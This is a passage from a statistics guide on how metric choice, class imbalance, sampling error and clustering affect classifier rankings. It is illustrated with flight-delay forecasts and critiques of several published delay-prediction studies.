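The best model by AUROC was not the best by AUPRC on 19 of the 48 datasets (40%). The share was 52% on the imbalanced datasets and 28% on the others. With so few datasets, this gap is only suggestive, since a simple test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.09.

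The 19 changes come from comparing two threshold-free metrics. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues did not include accuracy, precision, recall or F1 in this comparison, so the figure doesn't show how often those four disagree. That rate could well be higher for models with unmatched thresholds.

The Spearman correlation in the table is the ordinary correlation between the models' positions in two rankings. Between AUROC and AUPRC, the median Spearman correlation was 0.926 and the median Kendall's tau was 0.800. Both are high, but 23 models form 253 pairs, and a tau of 0.8 leaves about 25 of them in opposite orders. Both measures also count in full any agreement about models that nobody would shortlist. For example, a single decision tree was last on average by either metric, and any two metrics that place it last agree on all 22 pairs that include it. If two metrics differed only in the order of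 the top two models, tau would be 0.992 and the Spearman correlation 0.999, but an airport choosing one model would get a different one depending on the metric.

The top-three lists are more useful. AUROC and AUPRC typically had two of their top three models in common (a Jaccard similarity of 0.5), while AUROC typically had only one in common with log loss or the Brier score (0.2).

Averaging over datasets can hide these changes too. RealTabPFNv2.5, a model pretrained for tabular data, had the best average rank on both AUROC and AUPRC, even though switching between the two metrics changed the winner on 19 datasets. Other models changed rank substantially when the metric assessed probabilities. A support vector machine was 15th on average by AUROC and second by log loss. The model with the lowest calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies,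 was 22nd of 23 by AUROC. This can happen because a model that gave every case the prevalence as its probability would be well calibrated but unable to tell any two cases apart.

Some of the 19 changes are probably due to chance. Across all 94 datasets in the benchmark, Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues found no significant difference between any two of the ten models with the best average ranks. When several models are nearly tied, a new metric or a new set of test cases can easily change the winner. To attribute the changes to the metric, one would need to know how often the winner changes when only the test cases change.

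### Metrics that shift with prevalence

Van Zyl and Engelbrecht (2025), in *Analysis of classification metric behaviour under class imbalance*, studied how much each metric's value depends on the class ratio. They calculated each metric at class ratios from 1:1 to 1:1,000, using a grid of 10,000 combinations of true and false positives, each ranging from none to all. They also measured how much of each metric's variation came from true positives and how much from false positives.

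Accuracy, F1 and MCC changed at every step away from equal classes, while balanced accuracy and the geometric mean of recall and specificity stayed the same. With ten negatives per positive, the average shift (the published total divided by the 10,000 combinations) was 0.28 for F1, 0.14 for accuracy and 0.06 for MCC. Van Zyl and Engelbrecht rescaled MCC to run from 0 to 1. With 1,000 negatives per positive, the average shift in F1 was 0.47.

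These results concern the metrics' values, not how they rank models. Van Zyl and Engelbrecht ran a further test on six real datasets, but they trained only one logistic regression per dataset, so there were no models to rank.

Balanced accuracy rose from 0.691 to 0.871 between two of those datasets, even though its formula doesn't depend on class proportions. Both contained census records, and the second was made from the first by removing most of the common class so that the classes were equal in size. The score probably rose because undersampling led the model to flag more of the rare class at the default threshold. A shortlist based on balanced accuracy therefore depends on the choice of threshold as much as any other.

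### A more accurate model with far worse probabilities

Liu and colleagues evaluated models on ten classification datasets with five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. On a dataset of 1,728 cars in four categories of acceptability, a decision tree was more accurate than a random forest (0.9167 compared with 0.9039), but its log loss was about nine times as high (3.0035 compared with 0.3350). Lower log loss is better, so the tree ranks first on accuracy and the forest ranks first on log loss. On a census dataset, the two models had similar accuracy, and the tree's log loss was again much worse.

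The tree's log loss is its error rate multiplied by a software constant. A fully grown tree usually gives each case a probability of 0 or 1, so a wrong prediction has an infinite log loss. Software avoids this by replacing 0 with a tiny number, commonly about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, whose negative logarithm is 36.04. The tree was wrong about 8.33% of the cars, and 0.0833 × 36.04 is 3.00, almost exactly the reported figure.

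The tree ranks behind the forest on log loss for any penalty above about 4 per error, so the ranking doesn't depend on that constant. But "nine times worse" does, so the ratio is a poor measure of how much harm the tree's probabilities would do. Someone who needs only the most likely category has a slight reason to prefer the tree, but it's no use for setting a threshold from costs, because its probabilities are all 0 or 1 and moving the threshold between them doesn't change any prediction.

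### How far chance can move a score

Even if the metric is right, the scores are estimates from a limited number of flights. If a model finds a share r of P late flights, and the flights are independent, the 95% margin of error for its recall is roughly

1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / P)

With 100 late flights, M4's recall of 0.60 has a margin of error of 0.10, so values from 0.50 to 0.70 are plausible. With only 20 late flights, the margin is 0.21 and the range is 0.39 to 0.81. Adding on-time flights doesn't narrow the range, because recall uses only the late ones. Accuracy has a much smaller margin, 0.02 for M4 on the 1,000 flights, but mostly because it counts on-time flights that any model would get right.

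Small numbers of positives also explain many differences between parts of a dataset. On breast cancer data, Liu and colleagues report an average recall of 0.948 across five parts but only 0.929 in one of them, and they treat the drop as clinically important. Each part held about 42 malignant tumours, so a recall of 0.929 means the model missed three. Missing two would have given 0.952, which is above the average.

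### Comparing two models on the same flights

Two models' separate margins of error don't reliably show whether one model is better. Models tested on the same flights tend to find the same easy delays and miss the same hard ones, so their scores rise and fall together from sample to sample. This makes the difference between their scores less uncertain than the separate margins imply.

A paired bootstrap takes this into account. The evaluator draws 1,000 flights at random, with replacement, from the 1,000 in the test set, so some appear several times and others not at all. Both models' predictions are kept together for each flight drawn. The evaluator calculates both F1 scores on the new sample, records the difference, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval.

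If M2 to M6 are one model at five thresholds, a normal approximation to this procedure gives:

| Difference in F1 | Estimate | 95% interval | Share of resamples in which the first model leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 minus M5 | 0.037 | −0.017 to 0.091 | 91% |
| M4 minus M3 | 0.045 | −0.031 to 0.121 | 88% |
| M5 minus M3 | 0.008 | −0.083 to 0.100 | 57% |

All three intervals include zero. M4 has the highest F1 in about 80% of resamples. Second place is close to 50-50, and the F1 shortlist of M4 and M5 recurs in only 57% of resamples. With 200 flights and 20 delays in the same proportions, M4 would come first only about half the time. The airport would need about 4,400 flights, 440 of them late, to have an 80% chance that the interval for M4 and M5 excludes zero.

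The conflict between the precision and recall shortlists, by contrast, is not due to chance. Each threshold flags everything the previous one did, so M5 and M6 always have the highest recall, apart from ties. M4 would overtake M3 on precision in fewer than one resample in 1,000. More data would settle whether M3 or M5 has the higher F1, but the precision and recall shortlists would still differ.

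Ignoring the pairing would nearly double the margin for M4 and M5, from 0.054 to 0.106. Pairing also matters for accuracy. On the car data, the decision tree classified about 22 more of the 1,728 cars correctly than the other model did. The comparison depends only on the cars that exactly one of the two models classified correctly, and a lead of 22 is statistically significant only if there were fewer than about 126 such cars.

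### Tests for differences in F-beta

*A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* (Hsu, Liu and Shyr, 2026) provides formulas that replace the resampling. For a given number of positives and negatives, it treats the true positives and false positives as independent binomial counts, like the number of heads in two series of coin tosses. Each possible pair of counts has a known probability and F1, which together give the exact distribution of F1. The method covers any F-beta, uses a normal approximation for large samples, and produces confidence intervals, tests and sample sizes.

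Its power calculations show how little a small test set can establish. The table gives the chance of detecting a difference between a model with an F1 of 0.615 (precision 0.5, recall 0.8) and one with an F1 of 0.720 (precision 0.6, recall 0.9), at the usual 5% significance level.

| Cases | Positives | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 100 | 0.865 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.465 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.259 |
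| 1,000 | 20 | 0.192 |

The last two rows have the same number of positives, but the test with 1,000 cases has less power than the test with 50. So the number of positives limits what an evaluator can learn about F1, and the size of the test set does not.

The method assumes that the two models' predictions are independent, even on a shared dataset. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail, for instance when one model is an improved version of the other, and that the test then loses power. The method is better suited to planning a study than to comparing M4 with M5, for which a paired method is available.

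A significant difference in F1 also doesn't show which errors caused it. Hsu and colleagues reanalyse two prenatal tests for Down's syndrome in 15,841 pregnancies, 38 of them affected. A DNA test found all 38 with 9 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.894. Standard screening found 30 with 854 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.065. If standard screening had found all 38, its F1 would still have been only 0.082, so nearly the whole gap comes from false alarms. Hsu and colleagues calculate that a study a tenth the size, with four affected pregnancies, would have a 98% chance of detecting the difference. Such a study could confirm the gap in false alarms, but four cases are too few to estimate reliably how many affected pregnancies each test misses.

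They also note that the gap in F1 (0.829) was far larger than the gap in AUROC (0.041), and conclude that F1 is the more sensitive metric under imbalance. But the two metrics are on different scales, so their gaps can't be compared this way, and the original study had already found the difference in AUROC significant (p = 0.001).

### Flights on the same day are not independent

The margins so far assume that each flight is independent evidence. But a storm delays many flights at once, and an aircraft that arrives late often departs late. Forecasts for the same day are linked too. On a stormy day a model may give every flight a high score and catch nearly all the delays, while on a calm day it may miss most of them. A hundred late flights from ten days therefore contain less information than a hundred from a hundred days.

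A standard formula multiplies the variance of recall by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of late flights per day and ρ is the correlation between whether the model catches one late flight and whether it catches another on the same day. If the 100 late flights come from ten days with ten each, and ρ is 0.1, the variance is 1.9 times as large. The margin for M4's recall grows from 0.10 to 0.13.

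*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) provides intervals and paired tests for data in such clusters. The method adds up the confusion matrix for each cluster and estimates uncertainty from how much these totals vary between clusters. It doesn't need a model of the dependence within a cluster, and it works for accuracy, F1, MCC and any other smooth function of the four counts. In their simulations, intervals that ignored the clusters were too narrow, while the new ones contained the true value about as often as they should.

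An airport can treat each day as a cluster and, in a bootstrap, draw whole days instead of single flights. Both approaches assume that the clusters are independent and need a fair number of them, so ten days are too few however many flights they contain. If bad weather lasts for several days, weeks are safer clusters than days.

Hong and colleagues also test for non-inferiority, meaning that a candidate model is worse than a reference by no more than a margin chosen in advance. This test suits a shortlist because a cheaper or simpler model may be worth keeping if it is nearly as good. Suppose an airport would tolerate a loss of 0.05 in F1. M5 scores 0.037 less than M4, but the interval includes losses of up to 0.091, so the data don't show that M5 is good enough, but they don't justify dropping it either.

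### Averaging over folds

Cross-validation splits the data into parts, called folds, and produces one confusion matrix for each. An evaluator can calculate F1 in each fold and average the results, or add up the counts from all the folds and calculate F1 once. The two methods can rank models differently.

Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, restate a theorem that explains the difference. When a metric is a ratio of summed counts, the pooled score is an average of the group scores weighted by their denominators. They apply the theorem to classes, but the same algebra holds for folds. The denominator of F1 is 2TP + FP + FN, so folds with many late or flagged flights count for more in the pooled score. The plain average equals the pooled score only if the denominators and scores are uncorrelated across folds.

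Suppose the 1,000 flights form two folds of 500, one from a stormy week with 80 late flights and the other from a calm week with 20:

| | TP, FP, FN in the stormy week | TP, FP, FN in the calm week | F1, stormy | F1, calm | Average F1 | Pooled F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 55, 45, 25 | 5, 15, 15 | **0.611** | 0.250 | 0.431 | **0.545** |
| M5 | 63, 90, 17 | 12, 30, 8 | 0.541 | **0.387** | **0.464** | 0.508 |

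M5 has the higher average score, but M4 scores higher on the pooled counts. The average gives the calm week half the weight, although that week contains only a fifth of the delays. The pooled score weights every flight equally, so it is the better summary for an airport that will use one model all year. The separate scores are still worth reporting because they show that M4 finds only a quarter of the delays in the calm week.

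Accuracy gives the same result by either method when the folds are the same size, and so does recall when each fold has the same number of positives. Precision and F1 can differ even then, because the number of cases a model flags varies between folds. When positives are very rare, a fold may contain none, which makes F1 zero or undefined for every model. The convention for handling such folds then affects the average.

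### Checking a shortlist

The following procedure tests a shortlist against both sources of change:

1. Choose the main metric from the decision, set every model's threshold by the same rule, and fix k and the smallest difference worth acting on before looking at the results.
2. Rank the models by the main metric and by one or two metrics with clearly different cutoffs. Record the top-k overlap and which models enter or leave, along with Kendall's tau.
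3. Draw whole days with replacement a few thousand times, rank all the models again each time, and count how often each one makes the shortlist.
4. Calculate a paired interval for the difference between the last model on the list and each model just below it. Keep any model that the data can't separate from the last one.
5. Test the enlarged shortlist on flights from a later period.

The last step matters because the best score among several models is usually higher than that model's true score. If five equally good models had F1 scores with independent standard errors of 0.04, the highest of the five would exceed their true F1 by about 0.05 on average. Models tested on the same flights have correlated errors, which makes the excess smaller but doesn't remove it.

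Resampling the test flights doesn't retrain the models, so it doesn't show whether retraining would change their ranking. If training involves random choices, the evaluator should also repeat it several times.

A shortlist doesn't have to survive every metric. If an airport's costs imply a threshold of 0.10, it loses nothing when M5 drops off the precision shortlist. Other changes do call for a response:

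| Sign of an unstable shortlist | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Two metrics give different lists, and the models flag very different numbers of flights | Thresholds set by different rules, or costs not yet settled | Match the thresholds, then choose the metric from the costs |
| AUROC and AUPRC give different lists | The models' curves cross | Compare the models over the range of flags the airport expects to use |
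| Models just above and just below the cut often swap in resamples | Too few late flights | Keep both, or collect more data |
| Removing one day changes the list | A single storm dominates the test set | Test on more days |
| Average and pooled F1 give different lists | The models do well in different folds | Use the pooled counts and examine the folds |
| Retraining changes the list | Randomness in training | Compare averages over several training runs |

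The airport should add M3 to its F1 shortlist of M4 and M5. M3's F1 is only 0.008 below M5's, and the two swap ranks in more than 40% of resamples. The longer list also protects against a poor choice of metric, because it includes the best forecaster by each of accuracy, F1, balanced accuracy, and net benefit at thresholds of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50.

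## Read and report delay forecasts with different delay rates

Published delay forecasts come from data with very different delay rates. Late flights made up 19.12% of the US flights in Shelke and colleagues' data, but 36.0% of the departures used to test the forecasting models in *Prediction of airport on-time performance*. Precision, F1 and accuracy depend on that rate, so comparing them directly can mislead. A reader who knows a model's precision and recall, and the delay rate in its test data, can rebuild its confusion matrix and estimate its scores at another delay rate.

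### Recover the counts

Let p be the prevalence, R the recall and P the precision. As shares of all flights, the counts are:

- True positives: pR, because the model finds a share R of the late flights.
- Flagged flights: pR / P, because a share P of them are true positives.
- False positives: the difference between those two, pR(1 − P) / P.
- False negatives: p(1 − R).
- True negatives: whatever remains.

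Dividing the false positives by the share of flights that are on time, 1 − p, gives

false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × prevalence / (1 − prevalence)

Accuracy is one minus both kinds of error:

accuracy = 1 − p(1 − R) − pR(1 − P) / P

For M4, the false positive rate is 0.60 × 0.50 / 0.50 × 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.067, and the accuracy is 1 − 0.04 − 0.06 = 0.900. Multiplying the shares by 1,000 flights gives the original counts. The method fails only for a model with no true positives, because its precision is zero no matter how many false alarms it raises.

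The final model of Shelke and colleagues had a recall of 0.715 and a precision of 0.597 on 707,147 test flights. Since 19.12% of the flights were delayed, this means the model found about 96,700 delays, missed 38,500, raised 65,300 false alarms and left 506,700 on-time flights unflagged. These counts give an accuracy of 0.853, which matches the published figure. Their schedule-only model found about 86,500 delays with 172,300 false alarms. Because the final model found more delays with fewer false alarms, it is better on every metric, and its advantage doesn't come from the threshold.

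Calculating specificity from precision and recall requires the prevalence in the test set. In the airport study, 29.91% of all flights were late, compared with 36.0% in the smaller set used to test the forecasting models. The random forest's departure forecasts had a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.64. With these values, a prevalence of 36.0% gives the published specificity of 0.74, while 29.91% gives 0.80.

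If a paper gives accuracy but not prevalence, the accuracy formula can be rearranged:

p = (1 − accuracy) / (1 + R / P − 2R)

Rounding limits the accuracy of the recovered counts. With 100 late flights, a recall of 0.60 means exactly 60 true positives, but a precision of 0.50 is consistent with 59, 60 or 61 false alarms. The error grows when precision is low. A precision reported as 0.02 could mean 39 to 66 false alarms per delay found.

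The same arithmetic can expose mistakes. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) tests whether any confusion matrix could have produced a set of published scores, allowing for rounding. Baygin and colleagues give an example with 50 positive and 150 negative cases, a recall of 0.84, a specificity of 0.94 and an accuracy of 0.9133. That recall and specificity mean 42 and 141 correct predictions, so the accuracy must be 0.915. They also show that scores averaged over cross-validation folds can fail this test even when there is no mistake.

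*The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019) tried to check 2,456 published results by rebuilding their confusion matrices, and found that 823 of them, about a third, came with too little information to do so.

### Restate precision and F1 at another delay rate

Suppose a model keeps its recall R and false positive rate f when the delay rate changes to q. By the formula that links the ROC and precision-recall curves, its new precision is qR / (qR + (1 − q)f). Its new F1 is

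F1 = 2qR / (qR + (1 − q)f + q)

The table applies these formulas to M4 (recall 0.60, false positive rate 0.067) and M5 (0.75 and 0.133).

| Delay rate | Precision, M4 | Precision, M5 | F1, M4 | F1, M5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.23 | **0.419** | 0.350 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.38 | **0.545** | 0.508 |
| 16.7% | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| 19.12% | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.638 | **0.648** |
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.684 | **0.728** |

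M4 has the higher F1 when fewer than one flight in six is late, and M5 has the higher F1 above that rate. The ranking changes because marginal precision, the share of M5's additional flags that are correct, is below the F1 cutoff at a 10% delay rate but above it at 19.12%, where it is 35% and the cutoff is 32%. The accuracy ranking also reverses, but only when the delay rate reaches 30.8%. An airport that relies on a published F1 ranking could therefore choose the wrong model for its own delay rate, even if both models behave as they did in the paper.

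Precision can be converted without knowing the recall. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) multiplies the number of false positives per true positive by

p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))

where p is the old prevalence and q the new one. M4 has one false alarm per detected delay at 10%. Going to 19.12% multiplies this by 0.47, and 1 / 1.47 is 0.68. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019) used the same factor to compare alarms in two intensive-care datasets, scaling the false alarms in one to match the prevalence in the other.

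*Steering LLMs?* (2026), a study of ways to control language models, uses F1 recalculated for a chosen prevalence, which it calls calibrated F1. Its appendix begins with a version of the F1 formula that uses true and false positive rates instead of counts. Inserting actual rates into that formula gives the F1 for equally sized classes, which for M4 would be 0.72 instead of 0.545.

### How well the conversion works

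Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, tested the conversion on real data. Their detector looks for sudden moves in the price of US share-index futures to identify the times of economic announcements. Official calendars show which detections were real. They ran it on three sets of dates:

| Dates searched | Share with a real announcement | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 1.000 |
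| First Fridays of the month | 82% | 0.910 |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month | 10.5% | 0.183 |

Averaging the first two precisions would give an estimate of 0.955 for the third set, over five times the true figure of 0.183. The conversion formula predicted 0.177. This test somewhat favored the formula, because Huang and colleagues used the recall measured on the third set and a false positive rate calculated from the detector's design. With only the rates measured on first Fridays (a recall of 0.68 and 11 false alarms on 36 dates without an announcement), the formula would predict about 0.21, which is still close to the true figure. The Federal Reserve dates included no negatives, so they could not be used to estimate the false positive rate.

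### When recall and the false positive rate change too

The conversion assumes that the proportions of late and on-time flights change but the mix of flights within each class does not. This is true if someone changes the delay rate by discarding on-time flights at random. Baygin and colleagues warn that it is rarely true when prevalence changes in real data.

Storms are an exception. In the airport study, 61.77% of winter flights were on time in normal conditions but only 36.20% in snowstorms, so the delay rate rose from about 38% to 64%. Many of the additional late flights would have been on time on another day. A model that relies on each airline's past delays may give these flights low scores, which would lower its recall. A model that uses the snow forecast may raise every flight's score, which would increase both recall and the false positive rate.

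The calm and stormy weeks from the cross-validation example show how large the error can be. In the calm week, M4 had a recall of 0.25 and a false positive rate of 0.031. If those rates had held at the stormy week's delay rate of 16%, F1 would have been 0.35 and precision 0.60. The actual F1 was 0.61, because recall rose to 0.69. The actual precision was 0.55, close to the predicted value, so checking precision alone would not have revealed the error.

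A better method is to keep separate counts for each type of weather and combine them in the proportions expected at the new airport. If one week in four is stormy, M4's counts for four weeks are 70 delays found, 70 missed and 90 false alarms. Its recall is then 0.50, whereas the simple conversion would have left it at 0.60.

The conversion also doesn't work between different definitions of a delay. Raising the cut-off from 15 to 60 minutes lowers the delay rate, but it also moves flights that were 40 minutes late into the on-time class. The model probably gives many of those flights high scores, so its false positive rate will rise.

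### Four published delay studies

Two further studies show the effect of leaving out the delay rate or the results for each class. *Aeolus* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 54.7 million US flights from 2016 to 2024 and uses parts of it to compare models. *Queue Up for Takeoff* (Aghanya, Vu and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network that treats each aircraft as a queue in which delays build up, then tests whether a model trained on US flights works in Europe.

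| | Shelke and colleagues | Xu, Yuan and colleagues | Aghanya and colleagues | *Prediction of airport on-time performance* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of late | Arrives at least 15 minutes late | More than 15 minutes late | Five classes, the first up to 15 minutes late | More than 15 minutes late |
| Delay rate | 19.12% | Not stated | Not stated | 36.0% of test departures, 33.7% of test arrivals |
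| Time of forecast | After the aircraft's previous flight lands, at the earliest | Not stated | After departure | Up to 36 hours ahead |
| Data split | Random, 80/10/10 | By date, 60/20/20 | 70/15/15, with the same class mix in each part | Random, 80/10/10 |
| Main results | Accuracy 0.853, recall 0.715, precision 0.597, F1 0.650 | Arrivals: accuracy 0.679 to 0.772, AUROC 0.557 to 0.623 | US: accuracy 0.927, weighted F1 0.932 | Late departures: F1 0.61 (random forest), 0.54 (gradient boosting) |
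| Cannot be recovered | Performance on later dates | Counts for the main comparison | Recall for delayed flights | Exact counts, because the rates have two decimals |

Shelke and colleagues report enough to recover the counts, but some of their inputs would not be available before a flight. One is AirTime, which in US government records is the actual time spent in the air. Others are the full day's rain and snow totals. The results may therefore overstate how well the model would forecast. They also acknowledge that a random split doesn't test performance on future dates, and that they calculated past delay rates for routes and airlines from data that included the test flights.

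Shelke and colleagues say they tested all three versions of the model on the same flights, but the published scores imply that 19.17% of the first version's test flights were late, compared with 19.08% of the second's. Rounding can't explain the gap, but two random samples of this size could easily differ by that much, so the versions probably had different test sets. This hardly affects the comparison of scores, but it would rule out a paired test.

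In the main *Aeolus* comparison, Xu, Yuan and colleagues report only accuracy and AUROC, so readers can't recover the confusion-matrix counts. Two of the seven models tie for the highest accuracy on arrivals, at 0.772, although their AUROCs are only 0.559 and 0.562. The model with the highest AUROC, 0.623, has an accuracy of 0.708. The tie could arise if 22.8% of flights were late and both models labelled almost every flight "on time", but readers can't check this without the delay rate.

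A second *Aeolus* experiment, on sequences of flights by the same aircraft, does report precision and recall. For arrivals, the four models' scores imply delay rates between 41.0% and 42.6%, about twice the rate in Shelke and colleagues' data. The paper doesn't explain why. The models shared a test set, so the four rates should be identical, and rounding is too small to explain the differences. The researchers may have averaged the scores over batches of flights, which could make the implied rates differ.

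At a delay rate of 42%, flagging every flight would give an F1 of 0.59, higher than all four models, which score about 0.40. One model's precision of 0.64 would fall to 0.37 at a delay rate of 19.12% if its recall and false positive rate stayed the same.

The *Aeolus* paper also reports that seven models had an average AUROC of 0.639 with a random data split and 0.582 when tested on later dates. Xu, Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to information about the test period leaking into training. That is plausible, but the data cover only 15 days, so the later test set contains about three days, which may have been harder to predict. The result is still a reason to expect the other studies' scores to fall on future flights.

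Aghanya and colleagues report only averages weighted by class size, which don't show how well the model finds delays. Weighted recall always equals accuracy, because weighting each class's recall by its share of flights and adding the results gives the share of correct predictions. Both are therefore 0.927 for US flights and 0.826 for European ones. Readers can't work out the 25 cells of a five-class confusion matrix from the remaining averages. They also need the class sizes to judge the 0.826, because if 80% of the European flights were in the first class, always predicting that class would give an accuracy of 0.80.

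The model is also closer to an arrival-time update than to a delay forecast, since its inputs include the actual departure time and the departure delay. The best US result also uses the minutes of delay attributed to weather, which Shelke and colleagues excluded from their own model because airlines record them after the flight. Without this input, US accuracy was 0.912, which is fairer to compare with Europe's 0.826 than the 0.927 in the abstract.

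The airport study is the easiest to check because it gives precision, recall and the number of flights for each class. Its forecasts for 16,633 departures, 5,986 of them late, give approximately these counts:

| | TP | FP | FN | TN | Accuracy | F1, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3,830 | 2,770 | 2,160 | 7,880 | 0.70 | **0.61** |
| Gradient boosting | 2,750 | 1,380 | 3,230 | 9,260 | **0.72** | 0.54 |
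| Never predict a delay | 0 | 0 | 5,986 | 10,647 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Always predict a delay | 5,986 | 10,647 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

The random forest flags about 2,460 more flights than gradient boosting, and 44% of those extra flags are correct. This gives it a higher F1 but lower accuracy. Weighted F1, the study's preferred average, is 0.71 for both models, so it doesn't show this difference.

It is less clear how far ahead these forecasts could be made. According to the study, its forecasting models use predicted weather, but their listed inputs include visibility and temperature at the time of the flight, and the weather forecasts described in the study include neither.

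Restating scores at a common delay rate changes how the studies compare. For arrivals, the airport's random forest has an F1 of 0.58, not far below the 0.65 of Shelke and colleagues' final model. At a delay rate of 19.12%, the random forest's F1 would be about 0.46, close to the 0.44 of their schedule-only model. This makes sense because a forecast made a day ahead can't take into account whether the aircraft's previous flight was late. The comparison is rough because one airport's flights differ from those of a whole country.

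### What to report

The table is a checklist for reporting a delay forecast, filled in for M4. The date split and time of forecast are invented. The costs are for an airport that spends €500 on each response and saves €2,000 when the flight is late.

| Item | Entry for M4 |
|---|---|
| Event and positive class | A flight is late if it arrives 15 or more minutes after schedule; "late" is positive |
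| Time of forecast | Three hours before scheduled departure, using only information available then |
| Data split | Trained on January to August, threshold checked on September, tested on October |
| Main metric, fixed before testing | Net benefit at a threshold of 0.25 |
| Threshold and how it was set | 0.25, from the costs: 500 / 2,000 |
| Prevalence in the test set | 100 of 1,000 flights (10.0%) |
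| The four counts | TP 60, FP 60, FN 40, TN 840 |
| Main result | Net benefit of 40 per 1,000 flights |
| Other results | Precision 0.500, recall 0.600, false positive rate 0.067, F1 0.545, accuracy 0.900 |
| Never flagging | Net benefit 0, F1 0, accuracy 0.900 |
| Flagging every flight | Net benefit −200, F1 0.182, accuracy 0.100 |
| 95% intervals, treating flights as independent | Net benefit 24 to 56, precision 0.41 to 0.59, recall 0.50 to 0.70, F1 0.47 to 0.62 |

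The evaluator should complete the first five rows before looking at the test results. A dated plan lets readers confirm that the evaluator didn't choose the metric because it favoured M4.

The four counts are most useful to later readers, who can use them to calculate any confusion-matrix metric and restate it at their own delay rate. Baygin and colleagues also recommend naming the software and its settings, such as the value it returns when precision is undefined. If the evaluator can publish each flight's date, score and outcome, readers can try other thresholds, analyze stormy and calm days separately, and compare a new model with M4 on the same flights.
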